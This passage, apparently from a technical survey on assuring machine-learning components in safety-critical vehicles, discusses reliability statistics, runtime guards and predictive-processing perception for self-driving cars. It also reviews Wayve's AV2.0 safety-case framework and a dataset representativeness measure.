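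At a belief of 95%, the formula requires no trials, because the team already has the confidence it wants. The method is conservative about everything except θ, so the safety case has to justify θ as carefully as it would the final claim. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional methods. A team that guards its sensor with another network can't do this. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) argues that trials matter more for systems with machine learning because most established assurance methods don't work for them. Without those methods, a team also loses a main source of strong prior belief.

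Both calculations assume that trials are independent and that the failure rate stays constant. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) allows for some dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability of a failure immediately after another failure. This matters for a camera because the cause of one miss, such as low sun, is often still there a moment later.

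### Confidence while the aircraft is moving

Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, propose a figure that a system could recalculate while it operates. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that taxis along a simulated runway while a neural network estimates its distance from the centreline. The claim is that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline.

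They calculate this probability with a dynamic Bayesian network, a statistical model of how uncertain quantities affect one another over time. The model uses the camera image, the neural network's current and previous estimates, and a monitor that detects unfamiliar images. It divides the runway's width into nine bands and gives the probability that the aircraft is in each. The level of assurance is the sum of the probabilities for the seven bands within 2 metres. The model can also forecast a few steps ahead, so the aircraft might be able to slow down before it strays too far.

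Pai's later method sets a requirement before anyone builds the component, and it has to convert a rate per image into a rate per taxi operation. The runway model avoids this conversion because it estimates the aircraft's position directly. But the model is partly learned. It interprets the images with 280 decision trees, which the researchers trained on runway images from the same simulated environments they used for the neural network. If those environments omit wet runways at dusk, both the neural network and the model that checks it may be wrong in those conditions.

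Asaadi and colleagues designed one part of the model to treat all positions as equally likely when its inputs are unfamiliar. This is sensible, but seven of the nine position bands are within 2 metres, so if the whole model gave each band equal probability, it would report 78% assurance even though it had no information about where the aircraft was. A team would have to set its threshold for intervention well above that. It would also need to check the model against the aircraft's true positions, for example by testing whether the aircraft is within 2 metres in 99% of the cases where the model reports 99%.

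### Which assumptions would have to be indefeasible

These numbers count in an Assurance 2.0 case only if the assumptions behind them are indefeasible. Some of those assumptions are within the team's control. Version records can show that the software didn't change during the trials. To make the trials closer to independent, the team can count each encounter once, no matter how many images it produced, and spread the encounters over many people, places and days. A second sensor or a human observer can record the people the detector missed.

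It is much harder to show that the trials represent actual use, or that the sensor and its guards have no shared weakness. Littlewood and Rushby's probability C helps show how much such doubt matters. Suppose the transport vehicle's team is 99% sure its trials represent the route. If the team assumes that the detector always fails when the trials don't represent the route, the probability of a miss can't fall below 0.01, a hundred times the limit of 1 in 10,000, even after a million successful trials.

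Assuming constant failure is very pessimistic. The team might be able to show that the detector would miss at most 1 person in 20 even if the trials were unrepresentative. The doubt would then contribute 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005, which is still five times the limit. In Assurance 2.0, this is a significant doubt, so the team can't simply accept it.

More trials of the same kind would not reduce this doubt. The team could instead restrict the vehicle to a route the team had studied more thoroughly, or depend less on the detector. For example, if the team improved the separate obstacle sensor in the earlier calculation from 1 failure in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the detector's limit would relax to 1 miss in 1,000, and a doubt of 0.0005 would take up half of that limit. The team would then have to show that the obstacle sensor was that reliable, which would take about 30,000 failure-free trials, and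 that it didn't fail in the same situations as the detector.

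## A self-driving car whose guards also depend on perception

The taxiing aircraft's monitors could use GPS to check the neural network because the runway's centreline is fixed. A car also has to keep clear of other vehicles, whose positions it can't get from a map or satellite.

Suppose a guard has to keep a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front. The check itself is ordinary engineering. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, has proposed rules of this kind called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, under which a car must never be the cause of an accident, whatever other drivers do. In a simplified version, the gap must be at least

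v × t + v² / 2b − u² / 2B,

where v is the car's speed, u is the speed of the vehicle in front, t is the car's reaction time, b is the braking the car can rely on, and B is the hardest braking the vehicle in front could manage. If both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), with t = 0.5 seconds, b = 6 m/s² and B = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 12.5 + 52.1 − 39.1 = 25.5 metres.

Engineers could prove that a program applies the formula correctly. But if the object detector misses a van 20 metres ahead, the guard has no vehicle to apply it to and lets the car carry on. If the detector places the van three metres too far to the left, the guard treats it as traffic in the next lane.

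*Model-Centered Assurance For Autonomous Systems* (Jha, Rushby and Shankar, 2020) distinguishes independent guards from integrated ones. An independent guard has its own sensors and steps in at the last second, for example by braking when a radar detects something close. Conventional software can do this, but the guard takes little account of what the car is planning. If the car swings wide to give a cyclist room, a lane-keeping guard might steer it back towards the cyclist. An integrated guard checks the car's plan some way ahead, so it needs a model of the surroundings about as good as the car's own.

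That model has no obvious source. One built with conventional software would probably be less accurate than the learned one and raise false alarms. If it were as accurate, the car wouldn't need machine learning. A second learned model would bring back the original problem, and it would probably be worse than the first because it would get less money and testing. Jha and colleagues therefore let the guard share the car's sensors and much of its software, or even its model, and concentrate on keeping the model accurate.

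Sharing data also carries the risk of Byzantine failures, in which a faulty part sends different information to different recipients. In the Adelard templates, Bloomfield and colleagues list these failures as a doubt about the data passing between a sensor and its guard. For example, the guard might approve a plan based on the van's correct position while the car steers by a wrong one.

### Trusting the learned part less, or making it trustworthy

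In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby describe two responses to this problem. The dependability perspective minimises the trust placed in a system's learned parts. It comes from traditional critical systems, whose builders are expected to understand almost completely how the system works and how it could fail. Nobody understands a large neural network that well, so engineers surround it with simpler components. The trustworthiness perspective seeks assurance for the network itself through how developers train, analyse, test and restrict it.

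The main argument for the dependability view is that tests can cover only a tiny fraction of the situations a car will meet. Jha and colleagues add an argument based on the tiny changes to an image that make a network give a wrong answer. They think these changes matter more as evidence that the network's correct answers are fragile than as attacks to defend against, which is how most research treats them. Several wrong answers may lie a few pixels away from each correct one. Accidents in critical systems often come from unanticipated cases that differ abruptly from similar ones, and success on a set of examples is little reason to expect success on those cases.

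There is also a good argument for the trustworthiness view, because a car in traffic can't do without learned perception, so somebody has to find out how well it works. In the SMIRK team's tests on unfamiliar human models, the component often missed the construction worker, which an argument about architecture alone would not have shown. Tests like these also provide the failure rates needed for any calculation about guards.

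In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby wrote that both perspectives have merit and that there is a spectrum between them. They are less conciliatory in their 2025 position paper, where they contrast "safe use of AI" with "safe AI" and urge engineers to stop pursuing the second. Yet they also call for research into AI-based checkers that are "diverse and demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". To demonstrate this, engineers would have to measure a learned component's reliability and show that the tests represent real roads, which the trustworthiness view also requires.

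### A box on the motorway

Bloomfield and Rushby give four ways to reduce the trust placed in a guard's learned perception: diversity, defence in depth, explanations, and very small operating domains. A scene from their 2024 paper, *Models are Central to AI Assurance*, can illustrate all four. A self-driving car classifies an object in its lane as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. Suppose the car is travelling at 25 m/s and the box contains a washing machine.

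**Diverse sensing.** The box looks the same to a camera whether it is full or empty, but a washing machine inside should return a stronger radar echo than cardboard alone. Jha and colleagues think it plausible that different kinds of sensor fail independently, but see no reason to assume this of several networks that interpret the same camera's images.

The car still has to combine the sensors' answers, and this can go wrong even when they have all detected something. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Jha and colleagues reproduce the classifications from the accident investigation:

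| Seconds before impact | Sensor | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar | Vehicle |
| 5.2 | Lidar | Other |
| 4.2 | Lidar | Vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Lidar | Alternating between vehicle and other |
| 2.6 | Lidar | Bicycle |
| 1.5 | Lidar | Unknown |
| 1.2 | Lidar | Bicycle |

Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path. As a result, it never correctly predicted the woman's path, although the sensors had been detecting her for more than five seconds. A safety case that relies on diverse sensors needs claims about both their independence and how the car combines their data. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that it is hard to show how much diversity helps in any particular system.

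**Defence in depth.** An emergency brake can treat any solid obstruction as a reason to stop. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 65 metres to stop, and the driver behind might hit it if it stops so suddenly. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore put a safety system between the main driving system and the emergency brake. The safety system uses a simpler learned model, which in this scene only has to recognise that something possibly hazardous is in the way. If it reacts when the box is 150 metres away, the car has time to change lanes or stop gently at 2.5 m/s².

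Because the safety system is learned, the claim in the case is only that it reduces the demands on the emergency brake, not that it makes the car safe. Suppose the main system heads for a dangerous object once in 1,000 hours, the safety system deals with 9 in 10 of these, and the emergency brake fails on 1 demand in 1,000. The collision rate then falls from one in a million hours to one in 10 million.

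A team can test the claim about demands by counting how often the emergency brake operates. The improvement in the collision rate is harder to show, because objects that two learned systems have misjudged may also be hard for the radar to detect. If the brake failed on 1 in 100 of these objects, the collision rate would return to one per million hours, and the safety system would have made the ride smoother without preventing any collisions.

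If the main system also reports its reason for treating the box as safe to drive over, another component can check that reason. Bloomfield and Rushby's 2024 workshop paper discusses this for language models, where an explanation may help a separate program verify generated code. In the motorway scene, the reason might be that the box slid sideways when a lorry passed, and the radar could confirm whether it had moved. The radar reading would be useful evidence because it comes from outside the network.

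A weaker kind of explanation identifies the pixels that most affected the network's answer, so that a guard can check whether they belong to the box or to the road around it. Jha and colleagues consider such checks prudent, but say that they contribute little to assurance and that changing a few pixels can often defeat them. Even an accurate explanation of this kind would show only that the answer depended mostly on the cardboard, and would provide no information about the washing machine.

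A micro-ODD is a narrow part of the operational design domain (ODD) with its own guard and claim. Bloomfield and Rushby take the idea from the safety researcher Philip Koopman and his colleagues. Their example is automatic emergency braking for "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph", about 130 km/h. This needs only a simple sensor and a model of how the car brakes, so engineers can assure it by conventional methods. US rules, as they stood in 2024, would require automatic emergency braking on new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029.

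City traffic would be another micro-ODD. A car travelling at 10 m/s can stop in about 13 metres, so a guard that braked for anything within 65 metres, as it might on the motorway, would stop the car unnecessarily for parked vans around the next bend. Using a separate guard for each micro-ODD avoids this, but the car then needs a selector to switch between them.

Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector to need machine learning, but they consider its task simple enough that the trustworthiness perspective may provide adequate assurance. That may be true of telling a motorway from a city street, but the selector's errors matter as much as a guard's because it can switch off the guard that the car needs. The case also needs a side-claim that the micro-ODDs together cover everywhere the car drives. Slip roads and motorway roadworks would be good places to look for defeaters, because a car there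 may be travelling at motorway speed among hazards more typical of a town.

### Predicting what the sensors will report

All these measures limit the harm a wrong model of the surroundings can do. Jha and colleagues try to make the model itself dependable. The model would be something like an annotated map, showing the road layout and each object's position, size, speed, type and likely intention.

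The model doesn't have to be accurate in every respect. If M is the model and W the world, the requirement is

a plan is safe in M ⇒ the plan is safe in W.

Jha and colleagues call such a model "safely approximate". It can include a pedestrian who isn't there, because that would only make the car more cautious than necessary, but leaving out a real one could make a dangerous plan look safe.

Most perception systems work from the sensors to the model. They run a detector on each new image and infer which objects produced it, which is unreliable because many different scenes could have produced the same image. Jha and colleagues reverse this direction with a method called predictive processing. The system uses its model to predict what each sensor will report next, and the sensor's software returns the difference between the prediction and the actual reading, called the prediction error.

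The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects, works in a similar way. Its update is

new estimate = prediction + K × (measurement − prediction), with K = P / (P + R),

where P is the variance of the prediction and R that of the measurement, so the less certain of the two has less influence. If the model predicts a van 40 metres ahead with a variance of 1, and the radar reports 42 metres with a variance of 4, K is 0.2 and the new estimate is 40.4 metres. Jha and colleagues want to extend this from quantities such as distance to an object's type and intention. The system could, for instance, keep one model in which an object is a pedestrian and another in which it is a bicycle. Pedestrians tend to cross the traffic and bicycles to travel with it, so the two models predict different positions in the next image, and the system favours the one with the smaller error. It wouldn't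 have to discard the object's history each time a sensor changed its classification, as the Uber car did.

The errors also provide a continuous check on the model. Small errors lead to small corrections, while a large error is a "surprise", which a second, slower level of the system investigates. This level can reason from general knowledge such as traffic law, and it can respond by adjusting the sensors or the model, or by moving the car, perhaps into the shade of a lorry when the sun dazzles the cameras.

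### Small, local and widespread errors

In routine driving, the van is 40 centimetres from where the model predicted, and the system corrects the van's position in the model. The safety case depends on the claim that small errors like this mean the model is close enough to reality to be safe. Jha and colleagues offer their own defeater, which is that the car might be blind to red cars. Its sensors would report none and its model would predict none, so the predictions would keep matching the sensor data until the car hit a red car. Different sensors would help only if they didn't share the blind spot.

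A model can also be wrong and still predict well when nothing is missing from it. Jha and colleagues mention a sensor that places every object 10 feet (3 metres) to the left. Another example might be roadworks where the contractor has painted new lanes but left the old markings faintly visible. The model directs the lane detector to look where it expects the lanes to be, which helps when markings are scuffed. Here it expects the old lanes, so the detector finds the old markings, the prediction error is small, and the car continues in a lane that no longer exists. Because the prediction influenced the detector's output, agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

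Jha and colleagues would look for such "systemic" faults in simulation by comparing the system's model of the world with the simulated world. They suggest that a few million miles, with rain and fog added, could give reasonable assurance. Because the simulator records the true position of every object, the test would reveal a failure to detect red cars, provided that simulated red cars affect the network as real ones do. The mechanism-parity experiments give some reason to doubt that they do.

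A local error affects one sensor or a group of similar ones. Jha and colleagues give the example of a van with a picture of a bicycle on its rear doors. As the car gets closer, the camera detector's output changes from "van" to "bicycle", which the model didn't predict. The second level can use the fact that the road is closed to bicycles to keep the van in the model. In general, the system ignores the conflicting sensor for a few frames and relies on the others, or assumes the scene continues as before.

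The defeater is that the disagreeing sensor may be right. If only the camera can detect a child in front of a parked lorry, and the system ignores the camera for five frames at 10 frames a second, the car travels another 12.5 metres at motorway speed, or 5 metres in town. The rule about bicycles also has exceptions. Jha and colleagues say that such reasoning can only make the model more conservative. This is true when the second level adds a "ghost", a possible vehicle hidden behind a truck, but deciding that a reported bicycle is really a van removes a possible cyclist from the model. The case would therefore need a separate argument that this inference is safe.

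When readings from many sensors conflict with the model at once, the world has probably changed in a way the model didn't predict, for instance because a pedestrian has stepped into the road. The system then has to revise the model or, in extreme cases, rebuild it from scratch by interpreting a few frames in the old direction, from images to objects. Rebuilding would mean using the less reliable method at what may be the most dangerous moment of the journey, which is a good reason to keep an independent emergency brake.

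A car might not recognise an object of a kind its detector has never learned, such as an overturned truck. Jha and colleagues, who refer to a Tesla crash in Taiwan in June 2020, point out that the truck would still hide things the model had predicted the sensors would detect, and their disappearance would be a surprise. The idea is ingenious, but it depends on the truck hiding something the model had predicted, and there may be little to hide on an empty road at night with worn markings.

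This example also reveals a gap in the outline argument. Jha and colleagues define systemic faults as those that affect a significant part of the possible inputs for significant periods, and local faults as those confined in space and time. A detector that always misses overturned trucks fits neither definition, because trucks seldom overturn but the fault lasts for the whole encounter. A few million simulated miles might not include an overturned truck, and waiting a few frames wouldn't help. In an Assurance 2.0 case, this would be an undercutting defeater for the side-claim that the list of faults is complete, and the team would need another branch for rare but persistent faults.

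Jha and colleagues call their paper purely conceptual. It has no case study and leaves the search for defeaters and the assessment of confidence to later work. They also want later work to inject faults in simulation and check whether surprises occur when they should. In 2020, they preferred integrated guards for the car's overall safety and endorsed independent ones for last-second protection. By 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby were recommending layers of diverse, assured guards for the near term and describing assured perception, "possibly based on predictive processing", as a longer-term challenge. Starting with guards seems right, because a team can assure an emergency brake now.

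The 2025 paper adds that a case must consider failures caused by a system's complexity and by interactions between its parts. On the motorway, the safety system might start changing lanes to avoid the box, and the emergency brake might then operate halfway through, leaving the car stopped across two lanes. Each guard would have done what its own claim required. The team therefore has to design and test the layers together, and the micro-ODD claims can't be entirely separate.

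### Uncertainty that belongs to the road

Some safety researchers doubt that any design could remove all of this uncertainty. Burton and Herd, in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023), relate it to the complexity of the learned models and of the task itself. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) applies their account to automated driving, where the environment is unpredictable and not fully known, and the car is itself complex and has to decide on incomplete information. Together, these produce "assurance uncertainty", or uncertainty about how confident anyone can be that the car meets a claim.

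This is a serious objection to a method that requires a judgement no credible new information would change. New information arrives every day on a public road. Someone will eventually drop an object missing from every hazard list onto a motorway, so a team can't refute the doubt that its list is incomplete by working harder.

Assurance 2.0 doesn't require a team to refute the doubt that "the car will meet objects of a kind we haven't considered." The team could record it as a residual doubt, since *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) notes that a case can even reflect uncertainty about whether its top claim is the right one. *What's Really Different with AI?* similarly restates assurance uncertainty as a residual risk.

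The team could estimate that risk with a standard statistical method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If a log of N encounters contains N₁ kinds of object that appeared exactly once, the probability that the next encounter involves a new kind is about N₁ / N. For example, if 40 kinds of object appeared exactly once in 200,000 encounters, the probability is about 1 in 5,000. If the team can also show that the emergency brake fails on no more than 1 in 100 unfamiliar objects, then unfamiliar objects would cause at most 1 collision in 500,000 encounters. The team can compare that rate with the risk it is allowed to accept.

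The estimate assumes that the car stays on similar roads and that people can agree on what counts as a kind of object. It also assumes that the log is complete, but a car that can't detect red cars won't record any.

So Burton and Herd's objection still applies where nobody can put a limit on the risk. Of the four measures, the micro-ODD is the most direct response. A team that has studied one motorway for a year might be able to put a limit on the risk of unfamiliar objects there, even if it could not do so for a whole country. It could write the estimate into the claim for that motorway and keep counting how often new kinds of object appear. If they began to appear in 1 encounter in 1,000, the team would no longer have grounds for accepting the doubt, and the car should stop using the motorway until the team had reassessed the risk.

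## Wayve's end-to-end driving system: a case organised by lifecycle

Integrated guards rely on an explicit model of the car's surroundings, and some self-driving cars don't have one. The London company Wayve has developed AV2.0, in which a single neural network performs the whole driving task. In October 2025, Shufeng Chen and colleagues at the University of Warwick, with Eric Barbier of Wayve, published *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. The paper applies Assurance 2.0 to a car's development and use, with AV2.0 as the case study.

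### No detector to make claims about

In a modular system, separate software handles perception, planning and control. For example, the perception software detects a pedestrian, the planning software computes a path around her, and the control software turns the wheel. Engineers can set a limit for each part, as in the calculation for the defence transport vehicle's detector, and test each part on its own.

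In an end-to-end system like AV2.0, engineers train one network to turn sensor data into driving, and it need not produce a list of objects along the way. If the car fails to slow down for a pedestrian, the network may have missed her, or it may have detected her and responded badly, and the car's movements could be identical in both cases. A limit on missed pedestrians therefore has no separate detection component to apply to. Developers could train the network to report objects as well, but they would have to show that its driving depends on those reports.

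The effects of retraining are also harder to contain. A team that retrains a modular car's detector can often keep some of its evidence about the planning software. With a single network, extra training on roundabouts could change how the car passes cyclists.

A team can still make claims about the whole car, for example that it stops for people on zebra crossings in at least 9,999 of 10,000 encounters. Supporting this with 95% confidence still takes about 30,000 failure-free encounters, but recorded images are no longer enough. If the car brakes earlier than the recording vehicle did, the later images no longer match what its camera would see. The team needs real driving or a simulator that responds to the car's movements.

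Chen and colleagues organise the case around the work of developing and operating a car, so its structure doesn't depend on whether the car contains a detector. They want the structure to make safety cases complete, quick to build and easy to understand. They think the Adelard templates lack a general scheme for finding every argument and become harder to adapt by hand as systems grow.

### Phases, steps and factors

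The top claim is that the vehicle is acceptably safe. As in the Adelard templates, the case replaces this with a claim about meeting the requirements. It then divides the work into three phases and fifteen steps, most of them based on international standards:

| Phase | Steps |
|---|---|
| Requirements engineering | Gathering, analysing, specifying, checking and managing requirements |
| Verification and validation | Analysing what to test, planning, designing test cases, setting up the test environment, running tests, closing the test cycle |
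| Post-deployment | Monitoring, handling incidents, managing changes, updating and maintaining vehicles |

The third level applies 5M1E, a checklist factories use to find the causes of defects. The letters stand for man, machine, method, material, measurement and environment. A bakery whose loaves keep burning might check the baker, the oven, the recipe, the flour, the thermometer and the room temperature.

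Chen and colleagues adapt these factors to safety cases. Materials are what a step uses or produces, such as requirements, datasets and test results. Environment means the company's policies and working conditions, not the weather on the road. Measurement covers the checks on the other five factors.

For test planning, the case therefore contains claims about the people who write the plan, their tools, their method, the plan itself and the company's policies. Each has a measurement claim that somebody has assessed the evidence and found it good enough. Chen and colleagues attach the measurement claims to the evidence as side-claims, so the step from these factors to "the test planning is appropriate" still needs its own side-claim.

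Each factor and each measurement of a factor has its own subcase, a small argument with its own claim and evidence. The total is

15 steps × (5 factors + 5 measurements) = 150 subcases.

This is a minimum that excludes defeaters. Two defeaters for each subcase would add another 300 entries, many of which would need an argument in reply.

Drawing such a case by hand would be slow, so Chen and colleagues created fifteen Excel worksheets to collect its contents, one for each of the five factors in each of the three phases. Each worksheet has columns for the lifecycle step, claims, evidence, measurement claims and measurement evidence.

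### The three published worksheets

The paper shows three of the fifteen worksheets:

| Worksheet | Evidence | How the team checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Materials in the requirements phase | 9 kinds of document | Reviews, validation reports, a dataset score and audits |
| People in the verification and validation phase | 17 entries for staff CVs | Reports on each role's qualifications and experience |
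| Methods after deployment | 15 documented techniques or processes | Audits against ISO/TS 5083 and the cybersecurity standard ISO 21434 |

These worksheets have space for 30 of the 150 subcases. Chen and colleagues mark the rows for specifying and checking requirements as not applicable because other rows cover the same documents. That leaves 26 subcases. The worksheets list the kinds of evidence a case would need, but don't include Wayve's requirements or test results.

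**Requirements.** The first worksheet starts with high-level requirements for the operational design domain, the car's behaviour and the customer's needs. Reviewers check whether the domain and behaviour requirements are complete and correct, and a satisfaction report covers the customer's needs. The team then refines and prioritises the requirements and checks them for qualities such as accuracy and consistency. A traceability matrix, a change log and a version history show how the team manages the requirements afterwards.

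**Test staff.** The claim in the second worksheet is that the people responsible for each testing step are appropriate. The worksheet lists nine roles, including test manager, test analyst and system administrator. The evidence is each person's CV, which the team compares with the criteria for a "suitably qualified and experienced person". A test manager, for instance, needs a relevant degree, experience of validating machine-learning models and an understanding of end-to-end systems. Assessors check this through interviews or workshops and write a report.

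The test manager's CV appears in four of the six steps. If that manager's assessment were wrong, all four claims would lose some support. A larger case needs a way to trace this kind of reuse, because otherwise one weak document can be counted as four separate pieces of evidence.

**Methods after deployment.** The third worksheet covers monitoring techniques such as collecting data across a fleet and analysing cyber threats. The team investigates the causes of any incident with established methods such as System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which examines how unsafe control of a system can arise. For each change, the team assesses the impact, repeats relevant tests and updates the safety case. The claim in each row is that the technique is appropriate, and the evidence is a document describing the technique and an audit of that document.

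### Scoring datasets with OASISS

The most specific check on the network's data is OASISS (ODD-based AI Safety In autonomouS Systems), a method Warwick and Wayve developed to score training and test scenarios. The University of Warwick's *Driving AI with the first quantifiable safety framework* (2025) describes its three steps.

The first step is completeness. If a car is not designed for snow but will operate in London, where it occasionally snows, the datasets should still include snowy scenes so that the team can check whether the car responds safely when snow begins to fall. The second step, representativeness, compares how often conditions occur in the datasets with how often they occur where the car will drive. In the third step, developers may justify not meeting some requirements. This resembles accepting a residual doubt, although Assurance 2.0 would also require an estimate of the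 resulting risk.

The OASISS score is better suited to finding gaps in a dataset than to judging safety. The University of Warwick goes too far in claiming that it will determine whether a self-driving system is safe enough to operate, because a network trained on data with the right amount of rain can still drive badly in the wet. WMG, the Warwick department that developed the method, has also proposed guidance on the subject to regulators at the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, in *Guidance proposal for AI Dataset Assessment for Automated Driving Systems* (2025).

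### What process evidence leaves open

Even if every claim in the three worksheets is true, the car may still fail to stop for pedestrians. The claims are that the requirements are clear, the testers are qualified, and auditors have approved the monitoring methods. Having qualified testers, for example, doesn't show that the car they test is safe.

The test results would belong in the materials worksheet for the verification and validation phase, which is not one of the three published. If its claims were worded like those in the published worksheets, they would state that the results are "appropriate", which could be true of an accurate report on a failed test. To support the top claim, the worksheet would need claims about performance, such as a limit on how often the car fails to stop at a crossing.

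Process evidence helps defend such results. If a reviewer suspects that the testers misread the logs, evidence of the testers' training and experience helps answer the doubt. But process evidence supports a claim about driving only when combined with results. Little of it is specific to AV2.0. Apart from the expectation that the test manager understands end-to-end systems, nearly all of it could appear unchanged in a case for a modular car.

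The lack of a separate training step is more serious. Chen and colleagues include component development in the requirements phase, but none of that phase's five steps is training a network. In AV2.0, training largely determines how the car drives, so the case needs claims about which data the developers used, how they trained the network and why they chose one version over another. AMLAS, the process behind the SMIRK case, has separate stages for data and learning.

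The data are also easy to miss in the published worksheet. Chen and colleagues call the dataset a key artefact, but it has no entry in the evidence column. The OASISS report appears only as a check on the prioritised requirements. One fix would be to add a development phase with four steps: collecting data, preparing the data, training networks and selecting one. With ten subcases per step, the total would rise to 190.

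Chen and colleagues include the post-deployment worksheet partly because of data drift, when the inputs change, and concept drift, which might occur if a new traffic law changes the correct response to a familiar scene. The technique in the worksheet that comes closest to addressing drift is statistical process control. Engineers might plot the rate of hard braking across the fleet, for example, and investigate when it leaves its usual range. The worksheet requires a description of the technique and an audit, but not a particular measure, a threshold or a rule for restricting the car during an investigation.

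### Complete categories and missing doubts

Chen and colleagues say that the three levels ensure exhaustive coverage of the safety arguments. But the levels, like the Adelard templates, are so broad that almost any doubt would fit in them, so they don't help anyone identify doubts.

A reviewer who doubted that the car would give way to a person in a wheelchair could record that doubt under the training data, the design of the test cases or the monitoring methods. But none of those headings would prompt the team to think of wheelchairs, and a hazard analysis covering each kind of road user would be more likely to do so. The three levels are therefore better evidence that the team has considered each part of its process than that it has found every hazard.

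The example also casts doubt on the description of the claims as mutually exclusive. The rows marked "not applicable" show that neighbouring steps share documents, and the same gap in the data can affect several phases. The team must therefore link the affected subcases, although the overlap isn't harmful by itself.

A more basic problem for an Assurance 2.0 case is that the worksheets have no column for defeaters, although Chen and colleagues want the framework to make defeaters traceable. Their planned software will generate diagrams from the worksheets, so the diagrams will omit defeaters unless somebody adds a column.

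The measurement claims don't fill this gap, because they only confirm that evidence has met a criterion. For example, the test manager may meet every criterion but be responsible for both testing the car and meeting its launch date. The doubt raised by this conflict needs its own entry, because checking the manager's qualifications again wouldn't resolve it.

The claim that the framework scales is also mostly untested. The three worksheets contain 41 items of evidence and the same number of checks, or about three of each per completed subcase. At that rate, all 150 subcases would contain about 470 items of evidence. Reviewing each item for an hour would take one person nearly 12 weeks. A team could reuse much of this work between software releases, but it would first have to work out which items a change had affected.

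Software could help with that and with keeping the entries consistent. In the published staff worksheet, for example, the claim about running the tests refers to the people who set up the test environment, apparently because somebody copied the previous row. Chen and colleagues don't report how long the worksheets took to complete or whether reviewers found the case easier to follow than one built from the Adelard templates.

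### Checking claims against the car's performance

In *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, Wagner and Carlan (2024), of the safety company Edge Case Research, also organise a case around a company's work, but connect the claims more directly to how the car performs. Their top claim, that the "autonomous driver" is safe enough for its operational design domain, rests on three arguments: the organisation has a sound safety culture, it engineers the system rigorously, and it operates the system safely. To reveal when a claim may be false, they attach measurements called safety performance indicators to the claims. Crashes and traffic violations are lagging indicators, because they measure risk during operation. Leading indicators, such as the rate of perception failures, may give earlier warning. Wagner and Carlan require these indicators because audits "measure inputs to the operating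 system, not the system's outputs". If operation contradicts the safety case, the company may have to ground the fleet while it finds out why.

Lagging indicators suit AV2.0 because they apply to the whole car. The fault trees in the same framework would be harder to use because they assign hazards to functions such as perception and planning. Wagner and Carlan acknowledge that at launch a company has too little operating data to be confident in the lagging indicators. They describe safety arguments as usually inductive and invite readers to submit defeaters, so the framework is a useful addition to an Assurance 2.0 case but does not replace its treatment of doubt.

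### Putting numbers on representativeness

Chen and colleagues admit that their current measures are qualitative and "insufficient to support the argument of complex evidence". Besides the software for generating diagrams, they plan to find or develop quantitative models of how much confidence evidence deserves. They regard OASISS as a start because it quantifies dataset quality. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, OASISS is part of DriveSafeAI, a joint project with Wayve that also covers model evaluation and simulator validation. Work in those two areas could eventually supply the performance evidence that the published worksheets lack.

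Members of the same Warwick group have since worked on representativeness. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, divide driving conditions into categories such as "rain, city, night". If πₖ is the share of test scenarios in category k and θₖ is its share of actual driving, the distance between the two is

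D = ½ × Σ|πₖ − θₖ|.

D is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no categories in common. If 30% of the scenarios take place at night but only 20% of the driving does, D is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1.

The team doesn't know the exact shares for actual driving, so it combines prior belief with observations:

estimated share = (n₀ × yₖ + cₖ) / (n₀ + n).

Here yₖ is the share experts expect, cₖ is the number of observations in that category, and n is the total number of observations. The prior belief counts as much as n₀ observations. Suppose experts expect rainy city nights to make up 2% of driving, but 5 of 100 recorded journeys took place on such nights. The estimate is 4.9% if n₀ is 5 and 4.5% if n₀ is 20. The method calculates D for a range of values of n₀ and reports the resulting range, so a reviewer can see how much D depends on the experts' belief.

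Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues demonstrate this with 1,600 synthetic scenarios in 32 categories. D ranges from 0.0011 to 0.0045 with weights from 5 to 20, and they conclude that the scenarios are highly representative.

That result looks too good, because they deliberately included extra bad weather, night driving and heavy traffic. Applying their stated adjustments to the expected shares gives a D of about 0.11, more than 20 times their highest value. Their values also roughly double when the weight of the prior belief doubles, which suggests that D would fall to zero without that belief, as it would if the "observed" driving had the same mix of conditions as the scenarios.

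The example therefore illustrates the calculation but is a poor test of whether the method detects a mismatch. To test that, a team would need a separate record of driving conditions, such as traffic counts and weather data for the route. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues acknowledge that scenarios and estimates of real conditions often come from the same limited data, and leave this problem to future work.

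Realistic conditions also produce far more than 32 categories. Ten factors with three levels each give 59,049, so the team would have to model only the connections that matter. The method considers only conditions within the car's operational design domain, which excludes the London snow. OASISS's completeness step would still have to cover that snow. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues eventually want to use their results in an Assurance 2.0 case. That case would need a separate side-claim for the assumption that the driving record is independent of the scenarios.

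Other researchers are studying how broad networks behave. The University of York's SAFER-ADS project plans to simulate real-world scenarios to study what happens when engineers extend assurance from narrow tasks, such as classifying objects, to broader driving functions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) addresses driving systems that combine vision, language and action, using SimLingo as its example.

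## A small drone's detect-and-avoid system: finding and tracking defeaters as a case grows

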